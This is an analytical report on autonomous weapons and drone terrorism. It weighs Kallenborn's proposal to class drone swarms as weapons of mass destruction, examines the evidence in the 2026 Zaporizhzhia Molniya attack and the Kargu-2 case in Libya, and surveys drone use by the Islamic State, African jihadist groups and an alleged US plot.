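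Kallenborn could reply that 10,000 rifles need 10,000 people to fire them, while a swarm acts as one weapon. This real difference is what worries Russell, but Kallenborn's criteria don't include how few people an attack would need.

Landmines are a harder case for Kallenborn. A mine cannot distinguish a civilian from a soldier, and an army can lay as many as it can afford, so mines appear to satisfy both conditions. They also count as autonomous weapons under the Red Cross definition, and he says his conclusion could extend to any autonomous weapon capable of mass casualties. He can answer that a mine stays where soldiers put it, whereas a swarm might move into a town, but civilians walk into minefields, sometimes decades after a war. He could also say that deaths from mines are spread over time and place, while a swarm would kill many people at once.

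That second answer does not exclude cluster munitions. A cluster munition releases many bomblets over a wide area in a single attack, and a small crew can deliver it. The bomblets cannot distinguish between the people below, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians later, as mines do. Using more munitions causes more harm. Kallenborn might object that an army can use cluster munitions far from civilians. He quotes the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who wrote of the bombing of Dresden and Tokyo that conventional bombing need not be as indiscriminate as a WMD. But an army could also use an autonomous swarm far from civilians, against warships on the open ocean, as Kallenborn suggests.

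As he states them, the criteria are too broad. They would class landmines and cluster munitions as WMD, although governments that wanted to ban those weapons wrote separate treaties for them. Raising the threshold would not help, because enough cluster munitions could reach the higher one too. A better criterion might be whether a weapon would let a few people pick out and kill very large numbers of individuals. This would exclude rifles, mines and cluster munitions. It would also mean dropping the argument about civilians, since a swarm that recognised its victims perfectly would best meet the new criterion.

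### What the label would change

The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty restrict where states may place WMD but do not define the term. Kallenborn argues that both would apply to autonomous swarms if states classed swarms as WMD, and he wants the United States to declare that the treaties cover them. Other parties to the treaties would not have to agree, and neither treaty would affect a swarm flying over a city.

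The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention each ban only the type of weapon they name, so calling a drone a WMD would not bring it under either. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep WMD from terrorists, concentrates on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Kallenborn therefore suggests updating it to cover ready-made autonomous swarms and the software for them. This is the part of his proposal most relevant to non-state groups, and states could adopt it without agreeing on a definition of WMD.

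Viveros Álvarez accepts that the label might not restrict swarms immediately, but she hopes its stigma would deter states from using them and build support for a binding ban. She also argues that using a swarm would be an international crime. But crimes against humanity require a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, whatever the weapon, so a prosecutor would not need the label.

Classing swarms as weapons of mass destruction could have larger political effects. Kallenborn cites a 2012 Washington Post poll in which 17 per cent of Americans favoured military intervention in Syria, rising to 63 per cent if the Syrian government used chemical weapons against its people. He wants governments to debate whether a swarm attack should justify intervention too. The poll is poor evidence that the label would increase support for intervention, because the question named chemical weapons. People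 may have reacted to gas in particular, and might not feel the same about drones reclassified as weapons of mass destruction.

A recent American case shows how a government can use the WMD label for other purposes. In December 2025 Donald Trump signed an order that designated illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, as a WMD. "No bomb does what this is doing," he said, according to Axios' *Trump designates fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction* (2025). Del Terzo and Dunne point out that an order can't change statutory definitions, and that dealers do not generally intend to kill their customers. But an order can redirect agencies, and in this one Trump told officials to consider military help for law enforcement. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Labels Fentanyl Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025) warned of militarised policing, and noted that existing law allowed a response if anyone used fentanyl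 as a chemical weapon.

### Keeping the term, and the case against widening it

Some specialists would rather abandon the term "weapons of mass destruction". Cirincione (2005) wrote in *The End of “WMD”* that it confuses officials and the public and helps to justify policies that more precise language would not support. This was a common complaint after the invasion of Iraq, because the term had grouped suspected chemical and biological weapons with nuclear bombs. Enemark (2011) warned in *Farewell to WMD* that treating such different weapons alike could lead governments to choose the wrong countermeasures.

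Kallenborn agrees that the term is vague but thinks the alternatives are worse. "CBRN", short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, also groups a criminal's acid attack with a weapon that can destroy a city. Because it is only a list, it provides no basis for adding or excluding a new weapon. "Mass destruction" at least names a property that analysts can look for. He adds that arms control has worked unusually well for WMD. All the great powers joined the chemical and biological conventions, while 32 states, including the United States, Russia and China, stayed out of the landmine treaty.

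The point about new weapons is good, but the one about success is less convincing, because the conventions he praises ban particular weapons and do not depend on the general term.

Widening the term might weaken those bans. They contain no exception for small or accurate weapons, and a government can't excuse a chemical attack by showing that it killed only soldiers. Kallenborn's test depends on size and accuracy. If people came to object to WMD only for their size and inaccuracy, a government that used a small amount of gas precisely would have an argument that it lacks today. Widening the term would also add a weapon to the category that many armies want and might hold openly.

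There is some reason to think the bans on chemical and biological weapons would survive the addition of drones to the category. In *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'*, Panofsky observed that a worldwide norm forbids even the possession of chemical and biological weapons, while five states may legally possess nuclear ones. He considered this contradiction dangerous. But the conventions have continued to apply even though the category has long included a weapon that some states keep lawfully. Adding drones probably poses only a modest risk to the bans, as long as states do not change the conventions' own definitions.

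It would be greater if the label spread beyond the weapons Kallenborn first described, and there are signs of this. The summary of his later handbook chapter calls drone swarms "new weapons of mass destruction" without the words "armed" or "fully autonomous". In July 2026, Choussat (2026) applied the idea to autonomous drones more broadly, predicting that states would gradually create "an entirely new class of WMD". Without Kallenborn's qualifications, the label would cover swarms whose operators approve every shot, which his study explicitly excluded.

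## The July 2026 attack in Zaporizhzhia and the earlier case in Libya

Russell's warning and Kallenborn's proposal were not based on a proven case of an autonomous drone killing someone, but there may now be one. On 24 August 2026 The New York Times reported that a Russian drone with an experimental AI system had killed three civilians seven weeks earlier in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. In 2021, a UN report about a Turkish drone in Libya had led to similar headlines, which went well beyond what the UN's experts had written. The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is much better, but it has some of the same gaps.

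### The attack on the petrol station

On 6 July 2026 several Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. One of them exploded and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. According to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), the drone hit a wall and blew up before reaching its target, scattering fragments over the area. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone had failed to get round a building near the station.

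The drone was a Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing one-way attack drone. It was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a detailed summary of the newspaper's report, Ukrainian investigators think an operator programmed the drone before launch to fly to the petrol station. They think the drone then picked its final target by itself as it came close, using software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks.

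So people made the decision that put civilians in danger when they chose to attack a petrol station in a city. *Russia Launches 151 Drones, Bombs Ukraine Overnight, Kills 3* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reported that Russia had already struck petrol stations in the south-east five days earlier. If the drone selected anything itself, it was which part of the station to hit.

The software was apparently looking for a tank and missed, and nobody has suggested that it selected the three people who died. A drone with a human pilot could have hit the same wall and killed the same people. The case is quite different from *Slaughterbots*, where the drones recognise their victims' faces. It is closer to the Red Cross's concern that the person who activates such a weapon can't know exactly what it will strike.

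### Whether the drone was an autonomous weapon

It isn't obvious that the Molniya selected its own target, as an autonomous weapon does, even if the Ukrainian account is entirely correct.

If the petrol station was the target, a person chose it, and the software only selected where on it to strike. Weapons that do this are fairly ordinary. Once an operator has picked a vehicle, the Lancet, an older Russian drone, can reportedly aim for a weak point on it, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

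But if the target was a propane tank, the drone chose it. Nobody had pointed to that tank on a screen, and the operator had supplied only a place to search and a general description of what to attack. This second reading seems better, because the description would fit any similar tank, and a drone that works from a description could attack something its operator had never seen. Investigators could make the answer clearer by saying what the drone would have done if it had found no tank at the station, or had passed one on the way. A drone that attacked the first match anywhere on its route would plainly be autonomous, while one that could strike only inside the station's perimeter would be a borderline case.

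The distinction matters for the argument about small changes because a drone that needs a person to specify the building saves less human work than one that can search a whole city for targets. It still removes the need for a pilot, which is the constraint Russell expected autonomy to remove. Six drones flew to Zaporizhzhia apparently without anyone steering them.

### What the wreckage can show

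The New York Times relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined the remains of the drone that killed the three people. They had also examined other Molniya drones that struck the city, some of which had failed to explode and were largely intact. They gave several reasons for thinking the drones were autonomous. The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator to control them. Each contained a small commercial computer with unencrypted data, and the experts said the code showed what kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

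The code is the best evidence for autonomy because it includes a list of things to attack, which a drone flying to a fixed point wouldn't need. The missing antenna is a good reason to think that nobody was flying the drone when it crashed, but a drone flying to a fixed point doesn't need an operator either, and Russia has used such drones throughout the war. The camera and the computer might have been only for navigation.

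The code is also the hardest part for outsiders to check. Officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, and the reporters photographed the computers inside. The American company Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the computers were its products, which independently establishes what hardware those two drones carried. But the newspaper did not show the remains of the drone that caused the deaths, as Meduza points out. The descriptions of the code come from experts on one side of the war.

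Even a full copy of the code would show only what the drone was able to do, not whether its software had already found a tank when it hit the wall on 6 July. The drone may have crashed while it was still navigating, which would mean that an autonomous weapon killed three people before it had selected a target.

The main point of the Ukrainian account is still probably right. Before the attack, which killed three people, Ukraine had found similar wreckage with a camera and a computer but no antenna, so officials did not come up with the explanation only afterward. Several drones built the same way are also stronger evidence than one. Officials also say that Russia had been testing autonomous drones against Zaporizhzhia since May.

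### Where the computer came from

The computer is a civilian product for robots and costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia told The New York Times that it does not sell the device in Russia, but acknowledged that resellers offer it widely and that it can't track each device after the first sale. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, saw this as an example of how hard it is to keep technology from an adversary.

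On 12 August Ukraine's military intelligence service also reported finding the same model in a new Russian cruise missile. Its markings gave a manufacturing date of March 2025, long after Western governments had imposed sweeping export restrictions on Russia. CSIS examined 705 components relevant to AI from Russian uncrewed systems and traced more than half to companies based in the United States. Chinese companies had made less than 9 per cent, but Ukrainian authorities say that about 60 per cent of the foreign parts in Russian weapons arrive through China.

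This is a problem for Russell's plan to slow proliferation by controlling hardware. If years of sanctions have not kept a common computer out of Russian missiles, rules for civilian buyers are unlikely to keep it from a small group that needs only a few. Such computers are ordinary products, so buying one would not look suspicious.

Still, Russia is a state with intelligence services and friendly trading partners, so its success doesn't show that a terrorist group could do the same on any scale. Having the computer also isn't the same as having a working weapon. According to the Ukrainian account, Russia had been testing its drones against a real city for about two months before the attack, yet the drone used in the attack still flew into a wall.

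The history of the Molniya supports both sides of the dispute over non-state groups. CSIS found that civilian engineers and volunteers first developed it in garages, outside the official arms industry. The first reports of its use in battle date from May 2024. Its origin fits the view that people without a state laboratory can design a dangerous drone. But large-scale production began only after the Russian government paid for it and put a company in charge. The volunteers were also working for an army at war, which wanted their drones and tested them at the front, and a clandestine group would not have that help.

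### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2019 the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar sent his forces against Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised government. With Turkish support, the government's forces drove them back in the spring of 2020. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo on the country for the Security Council, described the retreat in a March 2021 report.

The panel wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, and by other loitering munitions. Loitering munitions are drones that wait in the air for a target and then crash into it. The panel said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to their operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

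This is a serious claim from an official body, but because of the "or", the sentence about the convoys would be true even if remotely piloted aircraft had carried out every successful attack. The panel did not identify a date, place or victim for any strike by a Kargu-2. It mentioned significant casualties in the retreat without saying which weapons caused them, and it did not state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone.

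The panel also didn't explain how it knew that the drones had been operating autonomously. A person can fly a Kargu-2 by remote control, so finding one in Libya doesn't show how its users flew it. The words about the data connection are ambiguous too, because a semi-autonomous drone can lose contact with its pilot and still hit the target the pilot selected. "Find" suggests that the Kargu-2 searched for targets itself, but the panel gave no evidence from a particular flight.

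STM's statements do not settle the matter. The company had advertised the drone's ability to operate autonomously. After the report attracted attention, STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told the Japanese news organisation Nikkei that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. Neither statement is strong evidence alone, because a manufacturer has a commercial reason to promise autonomy to armies and a reason to deny it when journalists ask about killings.

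The report attracted little attention outside specialist circles until May 2021, when Kallenborn wrote about it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In his headline, he wrote that someone had "quite possibly" used a "flying killer robot" in Libya. Other outlets went further in their headlines. NPR wrote that the UN report suggested Libya had seen the first battlefield killing by an autonomous drone, and the New York Post wrote that a killer drone had hunted down "a human target" without being told to. The panel had described attacks by a mix of aircraft on convoys and retreating forces. Within weeks, this had become a story about one drone attacking one person, although the report describes no such attack.

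The Libyan case is also weaker evidence of spread to non-state groups than it first appears. Russell cited it to show that the Kargu had already reached such groups. The panel attributed the drone to forces on the side of the recognised government, which Turkey backed. That government depended heavily on militias, so Russell's description is defensible for some of its fighters. But this was a state supplying its ally in a civil war, which is very different from a terrorist group trying to buy the same drone secretly.

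### Competing claims to be first

The Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon covers landmines, because they explode without anyone choosing the victim. Autonomous weapons in this sense first killed people long ago, so claims of a "first" killing are about something narrower, such as the first by a drone, the first involving AI or the first of a civilian. News reports often leave out that qualification.

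Within about a day of the report on the Zaporizhzhia attack, three different claims had appeared that it was a first. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system had caused civilian deaths. Ruberry wrote that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, which would include soldiers. CNN Brasil presented the attack as the first case in which equipment operated by AI had killed anyone. Bondar's claim is the easiest to defend because it is limited to Russia, civilians and documented cases.

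Even her version may need qualifying. CSIS concluded that Russia had "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat and had continued to develop its use despite civilian casualties. "Casualties" can include injuries alone, so her version and the CSIS finding may be compatible. But if a V2U killed a civilian before July, the petrol station attack was only the first case that investigators could reconstruct in this much detail, not the first to occur.

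Earlier incidents may also contradict the broader versions of the claim. A week before The New York Times published its report, Small Wars Journal wrote that the alleged Ukrainian test of ten autonomous drones would, if confirmed, be the first publicly reported use of such weapons against people in combat. That test, reportedly near Chasiv Yar, would predate Zaporizhzhia by two years, and Libya would predate both. But no wreckage or named victims support the account of the test.

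These weapons also tend to leave little evidence. A remotely piloted drone sends video to its operator, and both sides in Ukraine publish a lot of it. Small Wars Journal notes that a drone with little or no data connection may leave no operator's log and no video, which makes it hard to establish who was responsible or whether the attack was lawful. A drone that works properly also usually destroys itself. Investigators learned as much as they did in Zaporizhzhia partly because several of the drones failed to explode.

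Video does not always show whether a person or software was steering a drone. The Russian company ZALA Aero reported that its upgraded Lancet drones had hit fast-moving Ukrainian sea drones, which seemed to suggest that software had taken over the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the aircraft moved more as if a person were steering it. Reports could just as easily understate autonomy, because an army that has used an autonomous weapon against people may prefer not to say so.

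To prove that an autonomous drone killed someone, investigators would need to link a particular death to a particular drone, then show that software chose the target on that flight. In the Libyan case, the panel did neither publicly. In Zaporizhzhia, the link between the drone and the deaths is strong, and there is fairly good evidence that the drone was designed to select its own targets, but that it did so on that flight is an inference. Proving that a killing was the first of its kind would also require ruling out every earlier attack that left no wreckage, which is probably impossible.

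### How common autonomous targeting is in Ukraine

A month after the newspaper's report, McAuliffe (2026), a weapons technology specialist at the University of Notre Dame, judged in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield. She thought a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them was plausible within the next few years.

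This description of what most drones do is consistent with the account of Zaporizhzhia, which concerns a single attack during a series of tests. Ukraine and Russia launch so many drones in a month that a group of six, or even several hundred, would hardly change what is typical.

Other reporting supports her judgement. According to Meduza, armies have so far used machine vision on a large scale only in the last stage of an attack, to lock on to a target an operator has already chosen. Both sides are trying to automate more of the attack. Alongside Russia's tests in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister. No deaths from the Ukrainian tests had been reported by late August.

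Kakissis, writing at the end of October, gives the most recent detailed account of drones in regular use. Dozens of Ukrainian units fly the Lupynis, a drone whose software takes control for about the last 500 metres. At a demonstration, the pilot selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, then let go of the controls while the unarmed drone flew to it. The test team said that humans always select the target, which makes the Lupynis semi-autonomous. However, the company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, said that software of this kind could also allow a drone to choose a target.

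None of these accounts gives a number for drones that select their own targets. "Rare and mostly experimental" is a reasonable summary, though the V2U may be an exception. CSIS bases its view of the V2U on how the drones behaved in battle and on Ukrainian analysis of captured aircraft, which lacked the equipment an operator would need to control them. This is the same kind of evidence as in Zaporizhzhia and has the same limits. CSIS says Russia has achieved independence for individual weapons at the front, not autonomy throughout its forces.

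Much of the apparent disagreement comes from definitions. Before the July attack, Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reported, based on more than a dozen interviews, that fully autonomous weapons did not exist. It defined these as single weapons that can navigate, detect, select and strike without a pilot. The Red Cross's definition is less strict, requiring only that a weapon select and attack targets on its own. A drone that needed a person to send it to the right petrol station might meet the Red Cross's definition but not Euromaidan Press'.

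Loose language causes confusion in the other direction. *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, described Ukrainian Hornet drones programmed to lock on to targets around Mariupol and strike "without human intervention". A semi-autonomous drone also locks on after its pilot has picked a target, so the description fits both autonomous and semi-autonomous drones. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of target interception. That wording is hard to reconcile with the Lupynis, whose AI works in that stage. Ukraine's official position is probably that a person must choose the target, but a reader could easily take the sentence to mean a much stricter rule.

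### What pushes both sides towards autonomy

Jamming is the most immediate pressure towards autonomy. A drone that can finish its attack alone is less vulnerable to jamming, which was the main advantage the Lupynis team described to Kakissis. By itself, this advantage favours semi-autonomy, since a pilot can choose the target before the link fails. But if jamming breaks the link before the pilot has seen a target, the army must either accept a wasted drone or let the software choose the target.

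A shortage of soldiers also makes autonomy attractive. Euromaidan Press describes Ukraine as running out of soldiers and Russia as struggling to replace its losses. Shekhovtsov, in *Russia’s War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing*, attributes 70 to 80 per cent of deaths and injuries on both sides to drones. He argues that drones have forced both armies to move in small groups, which makes breakthroughs almost impossible and prolongs a war of attrition. An army in that position wants more drones in the air without training and protecting a pilot for each one.

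Each side also fears that the other will achieve autonomy first. Valeriy Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former top commander, has said that Ukraine must win the race for autonomy by 2027. The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, predicts that whichever side gains the greater advantage in autonomous systems will lead the next phase of the arms race. McAuliffe worries that such incentives will push aside the human decisions that protect civilians, such as judging whether an attack would cause disproportionate harm. Human decisions do not always protect civilians either, as the strike on the petrol station showed.

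A terrorist group would feel these pressures less. It does not lose pilots every day or face an enemy army's jammers along a front line, and a piloted drone may be enough for a single attack on a chosen place. Autonomy would help it mainly if it wanted to launch more drones than its members could pilot, or to keep them far from the attack. Its first autonomous drones are therefore more likely to be copies of an army's drones than ones it developed itself.

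## The Islamic State's drones and the groups and plots that followed

The Islamic State, the jihadist organisation that seized large parts of Syria and Iraq in 2014, is the best available test case for whether a non-state group can adopt armed drones at scale. Without government backing, it bought civilian aircraft, armed them and flew them in battle with human pilots, two or three times a day at its peak. It had both the motive and the opportunity to find out whether a few changes to cheap drones were enough to give terrorists a weapon of mass killing.

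### How large the programme was

In a 2025 article, the terrorism researchers Don Rassler and Yannick Veilleux-Lepage write that the Islamic State carried out at least 60 to 100 drone bombing attacks a month across Iraq and Syria at the programme's peak. They also quote Raymond Thomas, the general who then led US special operations forces. Thomas recalled that 70 of the group's drones were in the air over one 24-hour period in early 2017, during the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul.

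Thomas said that 12 drones were overhead at one point, so his account supports at most a dozen flying together, not all 70. Some of the 70 may have been scouting or filming, since the group used drones for both. Nothing in his account suggests that they were a swarm in Kallenborn's sense.

The Islamic State's drones worried commanders because they flew below the airspace that American fighter aircraft controlled and could still drop small bombs on troops. But the group used very few drones compared with the numbers in Ukraine today.

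The number of attacks also doesn't show how many people the drones killed. The drones carried small munitions, and Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage note that the group's propaganda exaggerated how well they worked. The drones did make it harder for Iraqi forces to move around. But the Islamic State did most of its killing with guns and bombs on the ground, and its drones never caused deaths on the scale that Russell and Kallenborn fear.

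### Why it is hard to repeat

Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage think most groups would struggle to build a similar programme, because the Islamic State had advantages that few others have, most importantly territory. The group governed whole cities, including Mosul with its factories and universities, and could experiment freely in much of the land it held.

The Islamic State also had money. According to the US Treasury, one front company handled more than $500,000 in transactions for drone equipment in the first half of 2016. One part of the group's supply network bought from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Recruits brought technical skills, and the group then standardised its methods and trained people to use them.

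This history only partly supports the argument about small changes. The Islamic State made modest changes to each drone, but it needed a large organisation to repeat them many times, replace lost drones and train crews. Another group could copy the drones fairly easily and still lack that organisation.

Some of these conditions matter less than they did. Commercial drones are cheaper, better and easier to fly than in 2016. Autonomy would also reduce the need for trained pilots, as Russell argues. But neither change gives a group a safe place to keep and test hundreds of aircraft.

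The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, are the only group that has clearly gone further than the Islamic State. They have flown long-range drones against Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Israel. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage attribute this mainly to Iran, which supplied equipment, designs and training. The Houthis also govern millions of people, as the Islamic State once did. Both count as non-state groups because other countries did not generally recognise them as governments, but they had many of a government's resources. Their programmes are therefore poor evidence of what a small terrorist cell could do.

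Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage conclude that a group without territory, reliable suppliers or a state's help will find it very hard to keep up a large drone campaign. They think such a group would be more likely to stockpile drones for one attack or a short series of attacks. They don't rule out a capable individual or small cell doing this.

The difficulty of repeating the Islamic State's programme is only partly reassuring, because *Slaughterbots* depicts sudden massacres by unknown attackers, who would not need to keep up a campaign for months. Still, a group planning one large attack would have to secretly stockpile drones without using any. The researchers consider arming a commercial drone a serious hurdle for individuals, and a stage at which investigators may notice them.

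### Long plateaus and short bursts

The two researchers place the Islamic State in a longer history. They argue that terrorists' use of drones has followed the pattern of punctuated equilibrium, the idea from evolutionary biology that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly.

In their account, the first stable period ran from the 1990s to 2014. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, flew an Iranian-supplied drone over northern Israel in 2004. It launched at least three more during its war with Israel in 2006, and Israeli forces shot them all down. The Palestinian group Hamas tried to develop its own drones, with little success. Activity elsewhere consisted mostly of abandoned or foiled plots, with some interest in chemical and biological payloads.

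The Islamic State armed commercial drones in large numbers between 2014 and 2018, and its methods then spread to groups in many countries. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage describe the years from 2018 to 2024 as a plateau because most of these groups copied the Islamic State's methods and few improved on them.

Non-state groups continued to develop and use armed drones during the plateau. The Houthis developed their long-range drones in those years, which the researchers acknowledge as a rare exception. Hamas used armed commercial drones and 35 one-way attack drones of a new type in its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, although gunmen did most of the killing. Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Islamist group that led the overthrow of Syria's government in late 2024, had a specialised drone unit and its own production sites.

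Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage's theory rests on one burst, and several cases before and after it fit poorly. They say that Hamas and HTS mainly developed what the Islamic State had begun, but steady growth with a single spike would look much the same. The pattern describes the past reasonably well but gives little help in predicting when the next burst will come.

### The forecast

Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage expect the war in Ukraine to set off that burst. They call the war an "innovation hub" and predict that terrorists will learn to use more drones at once, as well as faster and longer-range models. Much of the knowledge is public because people discuss the war's drones openly online. The researchers found that jihadist and far-right networks were sharing this material.

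States may also pass on their experience directly. The article cites reports from late 2024 that Ukrainian intelligence had supplied HTS with about 150 FPV drones and sent around 20 experienced operators to help it fight a government allied with Russia. If these reports are right, HTS had help with both the aircraft and the pilots, the two things Russell and Scharre argued about, but that help came from a state, as it did in Libya.

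The researchers think AI could make attacks more precise, but in the short term they expect groups to fly several drones under human control rather than an autonomous swarm. They note that even in Ukraine, people were coordinating the great majority of drones when they wrote.

They do not say when the burst will come, and admit that this is hard to know. The events of 2025 and 2026 can therefore show whether the forecast is right about the direction of change, but two quiet years would not have disproved it.

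### Armed groups in Africa

The two researchers named Africa as a place to watch because affiliates of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda there often face security forces with few resources, and events since then have supported that judgment.

In late October 2025 Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), an affiliate that fights in Nigeria and around Lake Chad, attacked four Nigerian army positions at the same time. Armed drones played a key role, according to *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026), an article first published by the magazine of the US military's Africa Command. The attackers killed five soldiers and burned a base. Nigerian troops eventually drove them back and killed 50 of them.

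John Sunday Ojo, a research fellow, told the magazine that several recent ISWAP attacks had succeeded because of drones. He expects a kind of remote warfare in which "the terrorists don't even need to struggle to achieve their aims". The October attacks still relied on a ground assault, which the drones supported. If the casualty figures are right, ISWAP lost ten fighters for every soldier it killed, which means many of its members must have been close to the fighting.

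Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), an al-Qaeda affiliate, carried out its first one-way drone attack in 2023. It has since launched dozens against soldiers and civilians in Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan research institute, counted more than 30 drone attacks in the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara, between September 2023 and June 2025. Of these, 82 per cent took place in the last four months of that period.

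That is a steep rise from a low base, to roughly six or seven attacks a month in the spring of 2025, about a tenth of the lowest estimate for the Islamic State at its peak. The true figure may well be higher, since some attacks in remote areas probably go unreported. Even so, JNIM and neighbouring groups seem to have made drones a regular weapon without approaching the scale of the Islamic State's attacks nearly a decade earlier.

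The count includes a JNIM attack on a Malian army base at Boulikessi that killed more than 100 soldiers. That toll is for the whole assault, in which JNIM fighters stormed the base, so it does not show how many people the drones killed.

It is also unclear how much the war in Ukraine contributed to the increase. Rassler told the magazine that the war was "a key learning laboratory", and Niccola Milnes, a co-author of the Moroccan study, compared the groups' improvised drones with those that Ukrainians build in garages. Both offer informed opinions, but neither traces a particular method from Ukraine to the Sahel. ISWAP and JNIM mostly arm commercial quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, much as the Islamic State did in 2016. The increase in Africa so far could as easily be the late spread of the previous burst as the start of a new one.

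Al-Shabaab, Somalia's main jihadist group, has wanted attack drones for years without making much use of them. According to member states cited in a July 2024 UN report, the group had stepped up its efforts to acquire drones that could carry larger payloads. Yet in May 2026 Solano still described its drones as mainly for reconnaissance. Authorities sometimes interrupt the supply. In 2024 officials in Puntland, a self-governing region of Somalia, intercepted five armed commercial drones that the Houthis had sent to terrorists in the country.

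Analysts quoted in *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (Ruberry, 2026) think that global jihadism, 25 years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, is too fractured to mount anything as sophisticated again, but that advanced technologies now pose terrorist threats that are just as dangerous. The record of drones does not yet support the second claim. A fractured movement also lacks most of what the Islamic State needed for its drone programme, so technology would have to replace a great deal of organisation for such a movement to be as dangerous.

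### The alleged plot against a White House event

In the United States the most serious recent case is an alleged plot to attack UFC Freedom 250, a cage-fighting show held at the White House on 14 June 2026. A federal grand jury in Ohio indicted eight men aged 19 to 32. The Justice Department's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies* (2026) lists two charges: conspiracy to provide material support to terrorists, and conspiracy to commit murder on federal territory and to murder a federal official. The charges are allegations, and all eight men are presumed innocent unless convicted.

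According to the indictment, the men began conspiring in May 2026, recruited members in online chat groups and planned to kill the president, the vice president, the prime minister of Israel and Elon Musk, among others. Drones were only part of the alleged plan, which also relied on firearms. Prosecutors say the men conspired to provide money, guns, ammunition, body armour, explosives and drones, and that at least one of them was going to act as a sniper.

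Two of the defendants, Tycen Proper and Chandler Scaggs, pleaded not guilty on 16 July, and the judge set their trial for 14 September. The Associated Press' *2 charged in plot to attack the White House UFC event* (2026) reported that the court record did not make clear how close the men were to being able to carry out the alleged plan. US attorney Dominick Gerace said it would never be clear what might have happened, but he thought it "pretty likely" that one or more people were driving to Washington "to do something". Scaggs's lawyer said there was a large gap between the severity of the charges and his client's naivety and lack of sophistication.

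WYSU's *Ohio mom tipped off law enforcement to alleged UFC fight attack plot* (2026) reports that the investigation began after Proper's parents told the authorities he planned to leave that weekend to meet people he had met online. Officials say he had recently spent about $3,000 of his high school graduation money on camping gear, food, body armour, guns and ammunition. An FBI official called the case a classic example of the public reporting something suspicious.

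If prosecutors prove their case, they will have shown that a group of Americans intended to use drones in a terrorist attack, but not necessarily that the group could have done so. The material support charge covers a conspiracy to provide drones and doesn't require that anyone had a working weapon. The indictment, as the Justice Department describes it, also doesn't allege that the drones were autonomous.

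The alleged plot also bears on the dispute between Scharre and Russell about coordination. Because it involved eight people in several states talking online, the authorities had many chances to discover it, and one worried family was enough. This makes Scharre's doubts about large terrorist attacks look reasonable. Russell could answer that a plot with autonomous drones would need fewer people, so there would be fewer relatives whose worries could expose it.

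### Ten years of warnings from the FBI

In July 2025 two federal officials, Torphy and Hardee (2025), told a Senate committee that the threat of a terrorist drone attack "remains significant". They recalled that in 2016 the director of the FBI had testified that drones "will be used to facilitate an attack in the United States". His reasons were that anyone could buy a drone without proving who they were, that drones were easy to fly, and that terrorists overseas were already using them.

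Their example of an earlier case is a 2012 federal prosecution for what they describe as an attempt to fly an armed drone into the US Capitol. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage, who appear to mean the same case, call it a thwarted plan to attack federal buildings with remote-controlled aircraft, and list it among plots that were mostly aspirational. The two descriptions give different impressions of how close the man came to succeeding.

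The Washington Examiner's *US 'should not be surprised' if there's a domestic drone attack* (2026) reported on 11 June 2026, three days before the event at the White House, that no such attack had taken place in the country, ten years after the director's prediction. In the same article, Charles Q. Brown, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that Americans should not be surprised if one occurred.

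The FBI's deputy director, Chris Raia, repeated the prediction that summer. In Fox News' *FBI warns battlefield-style drone attacks could reach US*, he said it was "only a matter of time" before the kind of drone attack seen in foreign wars reached the United States, and called drones the biggest threat at present. The prediction has no date, so it can't be proven wrong, and officials whose job is to prevent attacks have good reasons to warn too often. But the long wait for such an attack doesn't show that they are wrong, since drones have become cheaper and better since 2016 and groups abroad now use them regularly.

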